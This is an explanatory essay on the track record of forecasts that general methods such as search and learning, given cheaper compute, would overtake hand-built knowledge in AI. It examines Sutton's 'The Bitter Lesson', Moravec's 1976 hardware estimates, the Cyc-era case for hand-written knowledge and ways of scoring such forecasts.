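# Forecasts that general methods with more computing power would beat hand-built knowledge in AI: the track record

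## What was predicted, and by whom

Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about whether to write what people know about a task into a program, or to give the program a general procedure for finding good answers and a lot of computing power to run it on. Since the 1970s, some researchers have predicted that general procedures would overtake hand-written expertise as computers became cheaper. *The Bitter Lesson* (Rich Sutton, 2019) is the best-known statement of this prediction. Others predicted the opposite, and several people on both sides gave dates for their forecasts.

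Hand-built knowledge means facts, rules, features or strategies about a task that people write into a system themselves. In a program that plans drives across a city, it could include a taxi driver's rules, such as avoiding the bridge after four o'clock or taking the ring road when it rains. The program could instead use search, trying many sequences of turns on a map, adding up the minutes for each and keeping the quickest. It could also use learning, which means setting a system's internal numbers from data or experience instead of by hand. For example, it could work out how long each street takes at each hour from the records of a million past trips. Search and learning are general methods because the same procedure would work for another city, or a parcel service, with little change.

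Search and learning both use compute, the amount of calculation a system does in training or while running. The driver's rules need almost none, and a faster computer doesn't improve them, but it lets the search examine more routes and the learning use more trips. Most working systems combine general methods with hand-built knowledge. Here, people drew the map and decided to judge routes by minutes. In practice, then, the dispute is over how much knowledge people should supply and whether that share shrinks with time.

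### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton, a computer scientist known for work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, begins with the claim that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. This is a broader version of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated from earlier price data that this cost fell tenfold every five years. At that rate, a fixed budget buys a hundred times as much computation after ten years and ten thousand times as much after twenty.

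Sutton argues in "The Bitter Lesson" that most researchers have worked as if the available computing power were constant, because a research project ends before much more becomes available. Under that assumption, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. The essay takes its title from the pattern he says results. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first and is satisfying, but the gains later level off. A rival approach that scales up search and learning then produces the breakthrough, and the researchers who invested in human knowledge find the result hard to accept.

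Sutton grants that hand-built knowledge and greater use of computing power need not conflict, but gives practical reasons why they tend to. Researchers who spend time on one have less time for the other, they become committed to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to speed up with more compute. His deeper reason, given at the end of the essay, is that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only the methods that let a system discover that complexity for itself.

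The evidence comes from four fields. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Sutton describes the same course of events in Go some twenty years later, but there it was also important that programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but lost to hidden Markov models. These are statistical models that treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large data sets, later relied even less on hand-built knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks replaced systems that researchers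 had programmed to look for edges, simple solid shapes or SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing distinctive points in an image.

The vision networks that Sutton counts as a clear win for general methods still had some built-in structure, which fits poorly with his own advice. He says that modern networks use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every place in an image, so a designer who chooses it has assumed that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. That assumption is a modest piece of knowledge about space and symmetry, and Sutton names both among the things that people should stop building in.

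### What is history in it, and what is forecast

Most of the essay describes what happened in four fields, and historians can check each account. The forecast is in a few general phrases: methods that use more computation are "ultimately" the most effective, and leveraging computation is "the only thing that matters in the long run". The advice to stop building in human discoveries depends on this forecast, because a seventy-year pattern is a reason to change course only if it will continue.

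Sutton gives no date for his forecast and names no test that it could fail. Michael Nielsen, a science writer who comments as an outsider to the field, asks whether "ultimately" means five years, twenty or a hundred. Someone choosing a method for the next five to ten years learns little from hearing that general methods win in the end. Nielsen guesses that if anyone had tried the purely self-taught approach of the late-2010s game programs in 1997, it would have lost badly to that year's chess machine. Without a date, defenders of the forecast can also respond to any case where a hand-built system still leads by saying that the long run has not arrived. Scoring the forecast therefore requires rules that the essay does not supply.

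Readers have also overstated the claim. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton about a week later in *A Better Lesson*, and summarized Sutton's view as the claim that more computation and less built-in knowledge had "always" won out. But Sutton says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. A single year in which a hand-built system is ahead is therefore evidence against Brooks's version, but it is what we should expect if Sutton is right.

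The history has two further limits as evidence. Sutton chose four fields in which general methods had won, so his examples cannot show how often such methods win. Nielsen also points to computing tasks on which the pattern fails. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system or a pocket calculator, and in breaking large numbers into their prime factors, human mathematical insight has brought more progress than faster chips. Sutton was writing about AI research, so these cases do not refute his essay, but they do show that more computing power is not the best answer to every computing problem. Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher whom Nielsen quotes, suggests that Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. In particle physics or molecular simulation, where the symmetries are known exactly, building them in can save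 a great deal of data and compute.

The forecast also depends on the price of compute continuing to fall. Nielsen expected Moore's law to slow gradually, but thought computing power per unit of cost might still increase by another factor of a million over a few decades.

### Three claims that share a name

People who cite the bitter lesson may mean any of three things. The route planner helps to keep them apart:

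- **General methods win.** A planner that searches and learns will in time beat one that runs on the taxi driver's rules.
- **Scale alone is enough.** The planner needs no new ideas, only more computers and more trip records.
- **One general system will replace specialised ones.** A single program that also drafts letters and plays chess will plan routes better than any program made for routes.

Sutton argues that general methods using more computation beat hand-built knowledge. His essay also lends some support to the idea that scale is enough, since it says that only the leveraging of computation matters in the long run. But in its passage on speech, computation helps once it becomes available and someone finds a way to use it well, and the closing pages call for better methods of discovery, which researchers would have to invent. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient machine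 learning, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay or to a misreading of it. It treats scale as necessary but insufficient either to explain recent progress or to guide further work. That view is compatible with everything Sutton says about hand-built knowledge.

The claim about a single general system is also separate, as Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, make explicit in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They agree that approaches that scale with compute tend to beat approaches built on domain knowledge, but deny that this makes specialised systems obsolete. They expect that as compute grows, designers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still do better if it works only on proteins. A planner that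 learns from street data alone likewise uses a general method but is a specialised system.

They base this partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning algorithm works best for every problem, and partly on limited resources, since a system that spends its capacity on one task can get better at it than a system that spreads the same capacity over many. They add that training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at each when the tasks require conflicting changes to its internal numbers.

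The theorem is not enough to support the argument Goldfeder and colleagues make. It covers every conceivable problem, most of which have no pattern, whereas the tasks people care about have much in common. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on related tasks can help. They also count a large model that sends each query to a specialised part of itself as specialisation. By that definition, one program that beat every specialist could still count in their favour, so whether general systems displace specialised ones has to be settled by comparing actual systems in each field.

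*h1* (2026) extends the argument over general methods to automated theorem proving, where several groups have designed elaborate workflows around language models. A simple loop around a model, with more attempts or a newer model where needed, usually closed the gap to those workflows. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 competition problems, the loop matched the full score of a specialised prover at about \$18 a problem, compared with about \$74. Both sides use models that learned from data, and the hand-built part is the procedure around the model. The result favours general methods over hand-designed ones, but it does not show that scale is enough or that specialised models are obsolete.

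### The dated forecasts

In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He also predicted that within the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length. Simon and Newell based the forecast on heuristics, rules of thumb that imitate human problem solving, though it is sometimes mistaken for early faith in raw computing power. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* describes Simon's chess programs as models of highly selective, human-like search, in contrast to later machines that made up for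 a lack of chess knowledge with computing power.

Moravec took the other side in a 1976 essay. He estimated that the human nervous system was about a million times more powerful than the computers of the day, and predicted that in ten years a million dollars would buy enough processing power to put human equivalence within reach.

The fullest case for hand-built knowledge came in the 1980s. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, announced a project to write down, over about a decade, the common sense that encyclopedia writers assume their readers have. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, set out the theory. Their leading example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 candidate structures, and adding chemical knowledge in stages reduced these to one. They observed that a computer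 43 million times faster might have done the same job by blind search, but in 1965 chemists could already supply the knowledge needed.

The example rests on a mathematical argument, which is the best reply to Sutton's point about the price of computing. A program that considers *b* moves at each turn and looks *n* moves ahead must examine about *bⁿ* positions. Making the computer *k* times faster therefore lets it look only log *k* / log *b* moves further ahead. With the 35 or so legal moves of an average chess position, and no shortcuts, a thousandfold speed-up adds slightly less than two moves. Knowledge can reduce *b* itself, and cutting 200 candidate moves to 10 more than doubles the depth that the same computer can reach. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that speed removes a constant factor, while knowledge may reduce the exponent.

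Exponentially cheaper compute partly answers this, because it lets programs look further ahead each decade. Sutton's argument needs learning for the rest, because a program that learns from experience which moves deserve attention also reduces *b*, without anyone having to write the rules.

In 1987, Lenat and Feigenbaum conceded that a large enough increase in computing speed might solve tasks with a fixed endpoint without their principles. Their examples were beating all humans at chess and understanding spoken words in real time, and they also listed perceptual tasks among the possible exceptions. Three of Sutton's four fields are therefore ones where the leading advocates of hand-built knowledge had already accepted that it might not be needed. They expected it to win in language and common sense.

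Forecasts about computer Go varied widely. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times in *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". In the same article, David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, called brute-force search (examining nearly all continuations to some depth) worthless for Go. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the builders of the chess machine that beat Kasparov, predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that brute force would produce a Go machine of world-champion strength within a decade.

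| Made in | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Expected means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Heuristics modelled on human thought |
| 1976 | Moravec | A million dollars buys computing power on a par with a human nervous system | About 1986 | Cheaper, faster hardware |
| 1985–87 | Lenat and colleagues; Lenat and Feigenbaum | A hand-written base of common sense, then a system that reads its way to human breadth of knowledge | About a decade for each stage | Hand-built knowledge first, learning afterwards |
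| 1997 | Hut | A computer beats humans at Go | Perhaps 2097 or later | None given |
| 2007 | Hsu | A Go machine of world-champion strength | 2017 | Brute-force search |
| 2019 | Sutton | General methods that use more compute prove the most effective | No date | Search and learning |

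## How such a forecast can be scored

Sutton's claim that general methods win in the long run can be tested only if someone adds details that could prove it wrong. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge. To avoid this, a forecast about general methods should name the task, the hand-built method to beat, the measure of success, the compute each method may use, a deadline and a judge.

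For the route planner, someone could forecast in 2026 that, by the end of 2032, a planner based on search and learning will give shorter average journey times than the best planner based on drivers' rules. The test would cover 10,000 randomly chosen trips in one city. Each side could spend up to \$1,000 a day on computing, and the city's transport office would check the results.

Forecasts that leave such details loose are hard to score even over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so nobody could score the answers. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives two more examples. The blog's author had put an 80% chance on AI being able to organise a child's birthday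 party by the end of the year. In August, the author asked two AI models to judge whether this had already happened, and they disagreed. The author had also given a 20% chance that AI would write a paper fit for a top mathematics journal. By August AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but some readers doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper, and the forecast had not made clear whether the results or the writing mattered.

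Adding details to a claim can also make it easier or harder to meet than its author intended. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, advise choosing the most reasonable version that evidence could contradict, whether or not one likes the conclusion. The planner forecast covers one city and one deadline, so it is far narrower than Sutton's claim. Its failure would be only one case against him, and a fair test would need many cases.

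### The four marks

A forecaster can correctly predict which method will win but miss the date by decades, or get the date right but expect a different method to win. Each forecast therefore gets four separate marks to distinguish these cases.

| Mark | Full credit | Half credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome (who won) | The side the forecaster named leads on the agreed measure | It leads on part of the measure, or only when combined with its rival | The other side leads at the deadline |
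| Date (when) | The crossover falls within the forecast period | The forecaster misjudged the wait by a factor of 1.5 or less | The error is larger |
| Mechanism (how) | The method the forecaster named did most of the work | It was necessary, but so was another that the forecaster left out | A different method won |
| Generality (how much hand-built knowledge the winner held) | People supplied only the rules, the goal and the data | People also supplied built-in structure or some features | The winner depends on a large body of hand-written knowledge |

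For the date mark, a forecast of "within ten years" gets full credit if the crossover comes within ten years and half credit if it comes within fifteen. A forecast of "at least thirty years" gets half credit if the crossover comes after twenty years but before thirty. A forecast with no date gets no date mark.

The mechanism mark assesses the forecaster's explanation. Someone who expected faster search to beat the drivers' rules gets no mechanism credit if the winning planner led because of its trip records. The generality mark assesses the winning system, so it is relevant to Sutton's claim regardless of who made the forecast. A planner that starts with only a map and past journey times earns full credit. It earns half if its designers also built in the assumption that congestion spreads between connected roads, and none if it still needs several hundred rules about particular bridges and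 junctions.

Adding the marks together would hide which parts of a forecast were right. A forecaster who got only the date right would get the same total as one who got only the method right, but only the second could have told a researcher what to work on.

Half credit needs care because it gives graders the most room to be generous. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review whose authors grade their own forecasts, gives it to predictions that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as the size of an event. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, the report counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits and 57% with half credit. For the ten forecasts made in 2025, half credit raised the rate from 20% to 45%.

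### Forecasts with probabilities

The four marks do not reflect how confident a forecast was. When forecasters give probabilities, researchers usually grade them with the Brier score, the mean of (p − o)², where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) explains, 0 is a perfect score, 1 is the worst, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

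Suppose that, for each of three tasks, a forecaster gives the probability that a general method will overtake a hand-built one by 2032, and the general method does so only in route planning.

| Task (invented) | p | o | (p − o)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route planning | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Train timetabling | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Crossword setting | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.41, so the score is about 0.14. A bolder forecaster with the same leanings, who answered 100%, 100% and 0%, would score 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

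*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists the Brier score among the "proper" scoring rules, under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% does not give this incentive, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

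Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are easier. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and no insight into the others scores 0.125. One who has no special insight into the rare events, but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the even-chance questions, scores about 0.10 overall and looks better.

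The most relevant use of the Brier score is in Levermore (2023), which graded forecasts that machine learning researchers made in 2016 for 32 AI milestones. By Levermore's count, the researchers expected about 9 to have happened by early 2023, and 10 had. Their Brier score was 0.21. If they had placed every milestone 1.5 times further away, or 1.5 times closer, they would have scored worse than someone who gave every milestone a 50% chance, which is some support for a limit of 1.5 on the date mark. However, someone who expected 9 of the 32 and gave each the same 28% chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers therefore judged the overall pace well, but the score shows little further skill at telling which milestones would come first. Levermore's method may understate that skill, since it rounded most probabilities down to the nearest one the researchers had stated.

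Most of the older forecasts about general methods came without probabilities. Simon, for example, did not say how sure he was of his chess forecast. If we read his words as certainty, he would get a score of 1, the worst possible, for a confidence he may not have had. The four marks are a better way to judge forecasts like his.

### Claims without a date

An undated forecast that general methods will win cannot have a fair Brier score. The outcome can be recorded as 1 (true) once they win, but without a deadline it can never be recorded as 0 (false).

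Evidence can favour a claim with no deadline over a rival claim if the evidence was less likely under the rival. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one view. It is the probability of what happened under that view divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that in 2006 a supporter of general methods put the chance of a crossover in some field within twenty years at 60%, and an opponent put it at 15%. If the crossover came, the ratio is 60/15, or 4, and a reader who began undecided should now favour the supporter's view by four to one. If it did not come, the ratio is 40/85, which favours the opponent by about two to one, even though the supporter's belief has no deadline.

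Real forecasts can supply such numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on three tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and at the mathematics olympiad. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%, which makes the ratio about 2.5 in the experts' favour. The ratios for the three tests should not be multiplied together, which would give about 17, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all three results. They are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

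Sutton gave no probabilities, so anyone who applies this method to his essay has to supply them, and should base them on what his opponents wrote beforehand. Some famous victories count for less because his opponents had already conceded they were possible. Lenat and Feigenbaum, for example, had conceded that fast computers might win at chess. If that win was 90% likely on Sutton's view and 60% likely on theirs, it favours his view by only 1.5 to 1. They made no such concession about common sense, so the probabilities there might be 60% and 10%, and a win for general methods would favour his view by 6 to 1.

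### Hindsight and unequal comparisons

Choosing examples after the results are in can remove their value as evidence. One person might think general methods win in 90% of fields, and another 50%. If someone picks four fields at random and general methods won in all of them, that result had a probability of about 66% (0.9⁴) on the first view and 6% (0.5⁴) on the second, so it favors the first by over ten to one. But if someone picks four fields because general methods won there, four wins are certain on either view, and the result favors neither. Sutton's four fields have this weakness. The remedy is to list the fields before checking the results and to keep those where hand-built systems still lead.

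The word "eventually" also makes a forecast hard to score, because it sets no date by which the forecast can be judged wrong. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. The report graded this a miss in 2019, though by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. If the prediction had said "eventually" instead of "within a year", the report could have claimed a success.

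People can also decide what a forecast meant after they know the outcome. Rodney Brooks predicted in 2018 that the next big thing in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counts large language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. Language models are deep neural networks, so a stricter judge could have refused him credit. The word "general" is just as flexible, because a supporter can point to the learning in a winning system and ignore the parts that people designed. Forecasters can guard against this by specifying beforehand which parts are allowed. For instance, Planned Obsolescence required AI players of the card game Slay the Spire 2 to use a generic harness (the program that gives a language model tools and memory), so a win with a harness built for the game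 would not have counted.

Giving both sides the same amount of compute doesn't guarantee a fair test, because at a small enough budget even Sutton would expect the drivers' rules to win. A better test would give both sides the same amount of money, at the prices of the day, and repeat the comparison at several budgets. Those budgets should include the cost of collecting data, because a planner trained on a million trips relies on data that the rules didn't use.

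The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a forecast. In 2026 the AI model Claude Opus 4.7 took months to finish the video game Pokémon Red, and a month later the model Fable finished a related game in about 50 hours. Planned Obsolescence counts this as matching a typical ten-year-old, partly because a child's brain may do far more computation in the same playing time. Judged by hours alone, the first result would have been a clear loss for AI.

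### Tasks with no crossover yet

Hand-built systems are still ahead at some tasks. Leaving these tasks out makes general methods seem to win more reliably and sooner than they do, but it would also be wrong to count them as permanent failures. It is best to record them as unresolved, along with the time elapsed so far. Here are five invented tasks as they would stand in 2026.

| Task | Clock starts | Crossover | Years waited |
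|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1980 | 1990 | 10 |
| B | 2000 | 2012 | 12 |
| C | 1990 | 2010 | 20 |
| D | 2001 | None yet | 25 so far |
| E | 1988 | None yet | 38 so far |

If we leave out D and E, general methods won every time, after an average of 14 years. With all five included, they have won three times out of five, and the median wait rises from 12 years to 20. The average wait is harder to calculate because two of the waits are unfinished. If we assume that the chance of a crossover is the same each year for every task, we can estimate the average by dividing the total waiting time, 105 years, by the three crossovers. The result is 35 years, two and a half times the average for the finished cases alone.

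The wait should be measured from the date of the forecast or, for an undated claim, from the date when researchers first seriously tried a general method on the task. Measuring from the start of the winning project would make every wait look short. If a forecast's deadline passes before the task is solved, the forecaster loses the mark for the date, but the task itself remains open.

### What earlier studies of AI forecasts found

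Most studies of AI forecasts concern when machines will match general human abilities, and they have had few results to check. Armstrong and Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for AI of roughly human ability. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave one. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and 34 of the 95 placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. These results mostly measure how much forecasters disagreed. Many of them must therefore be wrong, but we can't tell from this which ones.

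The study's best-known finding, that experts predicted no differently from non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column recorded how people had arrived at their predictions, so Moravec and Brooks, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of the predictions by researchers working specifically on human-level AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers, though the samples were small.

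Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is more relevant to the bitter lesson. Grind is progress that comes from steady work and money, as with faster chips, and people can forecast it fairly well. Insight is progress that comes from new ideas, which arrive unpredictably. Armstrong and Sotala observe that forecasters who expect AI by a certain date because computers will be fast enough by then treat the whole problem as grind, and often give no reason to think that new ideas are unnecessary. They may be right about the hardware and still lose the mark for the date.

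Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged individual forecasts only by what was written at the time, because people tend to remember their old predictions as better than they were. They found that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field, was a plausible plan by leading experts but proved far too optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, did better in 1965. He foresaw, for the right reasons, that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, but he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were close to their limit.

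Armstrong and colleagues' most careful test concerned predictions for 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published ten years earlier. They split the predictions into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order, with two years' grace on the deadline. The volunteers rated the statements true or mostly true in 42% of cases and false or mostly false in 46%, and could not classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil himself had commissioned found 102 of 108 predictions correct. The two tests divided the predictions differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The gap is a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster judge the predictions.

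Collections of forecasts can also mislead. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many famous predictions to their sources and found that later writers had often exaggerated them. Simon's much-quoted 1960 prediction that machines would, within twenty years, be able to do any work a man can do comes from a passage that also lists jobs where people would keep an advantage. Muehlhauser also examined 65 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups. Early scientists who doubted that progress would be fast may have had less reason to write a forecast down. Only three of the forecasts dated from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power, so the collection includes no forecast from those years that human-level AI would come from hand-built knowledge.

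Recent studies use shorter deadlines and clearer measures. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The forecasters also expected three leading AI companies to reach annualised revenues of \$16 billion, but the figure was \$30.4 billion. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better across 38 questions than a rule that continued the current trend. A forecast that general methods will keep gaining should therefore earn credit only if it beats that rule.

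Brooks has kept the longest-running personal record of this kind. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He labelled each one "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and marks each date as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic when it arrives.

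A "no earlier than" forecast is lenient because it comes out right even if the event never happens. Brooks's forecasts become harder to get right only when he adds a "by" date. He predicted that private companies would fly tourists to the edge of space more than once a week, no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. He was right about the first date and, by his own account, too optimistic about the second.

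In the latest edition, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven predictions before their dates arrived, leaving 19 open. He also changed some of the tests. His forecast that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large US cities before 2028 originally meant cars with no human help, but he now counts services whose remote staff can step in, which makes the forecast easier to prove wrong. His "hemming and hawing" category, however, works in his favour. It covers technologies that seem to have arrived early but, in his view, fall short of what their makers promised, and he decides which ones qualify.

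## Moravec's 1976 forecast that computing power was the missing ingredient

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec was a student at Stanford, writing programs that judged distance from pairs of camera images. He worked on a PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, which was far too slow to match the speed of an eye. In May 1976 Moravec argued that a lack of computing power also explained the whole field's disappointing progress. Many influential researchers hoped to discover the laws of intelligence and expected that efficient machines would then be easy to build. Moravec thought AI was closer to engineering and needed about a million times more computing power.

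### The estimate

Moravec estimated how much computation human vision performs. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each image as a picture of a million points. Thin layers of nerve cells apply simple operations to the picture, such as picking out edges. The part of the brain that handles vision is about a thousand times as thick as one of these layers. He assumed that all of it computes at the same rate, which gives a thousand operations on each picture. The eye takes in about ten pictures a second, so human vision performs 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 whole-picture operations a second.

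A PDP-10 running a carefully hand-written program needed at least ten seconds for one such operation on a picture of 256 by 256 points. A full picture of a million points is about 16 times as large, so it would take 160 seconds. Human vision was therefore 10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million times faster. Moravec divided this by ten, because a program might not have to apply every operation to every part of a picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s.

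Moravec also estimated the information rate of the whole nervous system. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to switch a thousand times a second, which comes to 40 trillion bits a second. By a similar count, a PDP-10 could process at most about ten million bits a second. The ratio is about four million, though Moravec gave it as roughly one million.

Both estimates depend on guesses about how efficiently the brain uses its cells. But if the price of computing falls tenfold every five years, as Moravec believed it did, an estimate that is ten times too low makes the forecast only five years too early.

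Moravec's ten-year deadline depended more on prices. He reckoned that \$1,000 would buy the parts for a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10, if someone ordered them in bulk. A million dollars would then buy a thousand such machines, but he needed a million. At the usual rate of a tenfold fall every five years, prices would take fifteen years to fall a thousandfold. He shortened this to ten years by expecting prices to fall a hundredfold in the first five, as manufacturers put computer chips into stoves, washing machines and cars, and then tenfold in the next five.

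### Powered flight and McCarthy's reply

Moravec compared AI with the history of aircraft. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors with weak engines found it very hard. He wrote that with enough power even "a shingle will fly", and that engineers can improve the wings once they have poor aeroplanes to test. He argued that faster computers would likewise let AI researchers try out wasteful methods, compare the results and refine the best ones.

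The comparison to flight assumes that researchers already had methods that would work with more computing power. Moravec believed they did, writing that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems", which existing computers were too slow to run.

Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He called the claim about brute-force solutions "simply false". He saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times more processing power, a thousand times what Moravec had asked for. He thought existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI "may well include the million-fold increase".

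McCarthy also proposed a test. If Moravec knew a brute-force solution to vision, he could run it slowly on a single picture and show that it worked. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could apply all thousand operations to one picture in 1,000 × 160 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, and a newer model would need about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. When he revised the essay as *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), he left the sentence about known solutions unchanged.

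The test is a good answer to that sentence, but it doesn't address the argument about experiments. It works only for someone who already has the right program. If the program has to learn from examples, speed matters much more. At 44 hours a picture, a PDP-10 would need about 5,000 years to go through a million pictures once, while a computer a million times faster would need 44 hours.

### How the date moved to the 2020s

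Moravec kept revising his forecast and described the changes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). He recalled first expecting to reach human-level computing power in about ten years through an Apollo-scale effort costing a few billion dollars. The figure in the 1976 essay, however, is a million dollars, which is a good reason to score the original text rather than his recollection. By the end of the 1970s he no longer expected an Apollo project for AI and allowed about twenty years instead of ten.

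In the mid-1980s Moravec stopped basing his estimate of the brain's computing power on the thickness of the visual cortex. He instead compared the retina, whose wiring scientists understood better, with computer vision programs that did similar work. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the fullest version of this comparison. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 100 trillion. He had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by volume, and got 10 trillion.

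| Written | Operations a second to match a brain | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 1 trillion (a million PDP-10s) | Available for \$1 million in about 1986 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | Available for \$10,000 by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1991 | 10 trillion | Powerful enough hardware before 2041 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Available for about \$1,000 in the 2020s |

These are dates for hardware, and Moravec usually expected intelligence to come later. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he described four generations of robots, starting with simple machines in about 2000 to 2010 and ending with ones that reason like people in 2030 to 2040. A few years later, in *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050.

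Moravec's later figures also show that his 1976 price forecast was far off. In the mid-1980s a workstation about as fast as a PDP-10 cost around \$10,000, so a million dollars bought about a hundred of them, not the million he had forecast. In 1990 that much power still cost \$1,000 in a cheap personal computer, the price he had assumed for 1976. His starting price covered only bare parts bought in bulk, but the gap is still large. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that did more than 10 trillion operations a second and cost about \$6 million, a record low for that speed. Each million dollars therefore bought over 1.6 trillion operations a second, so by 2004 computing power had fallen to the price Moravec had forecast for 1986.

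The 1998 forecast was much more accurate. By 2025, a graphics card costing about \$1,000 could do more than 100 trillion operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use, though only about half as many at ordinary precision.

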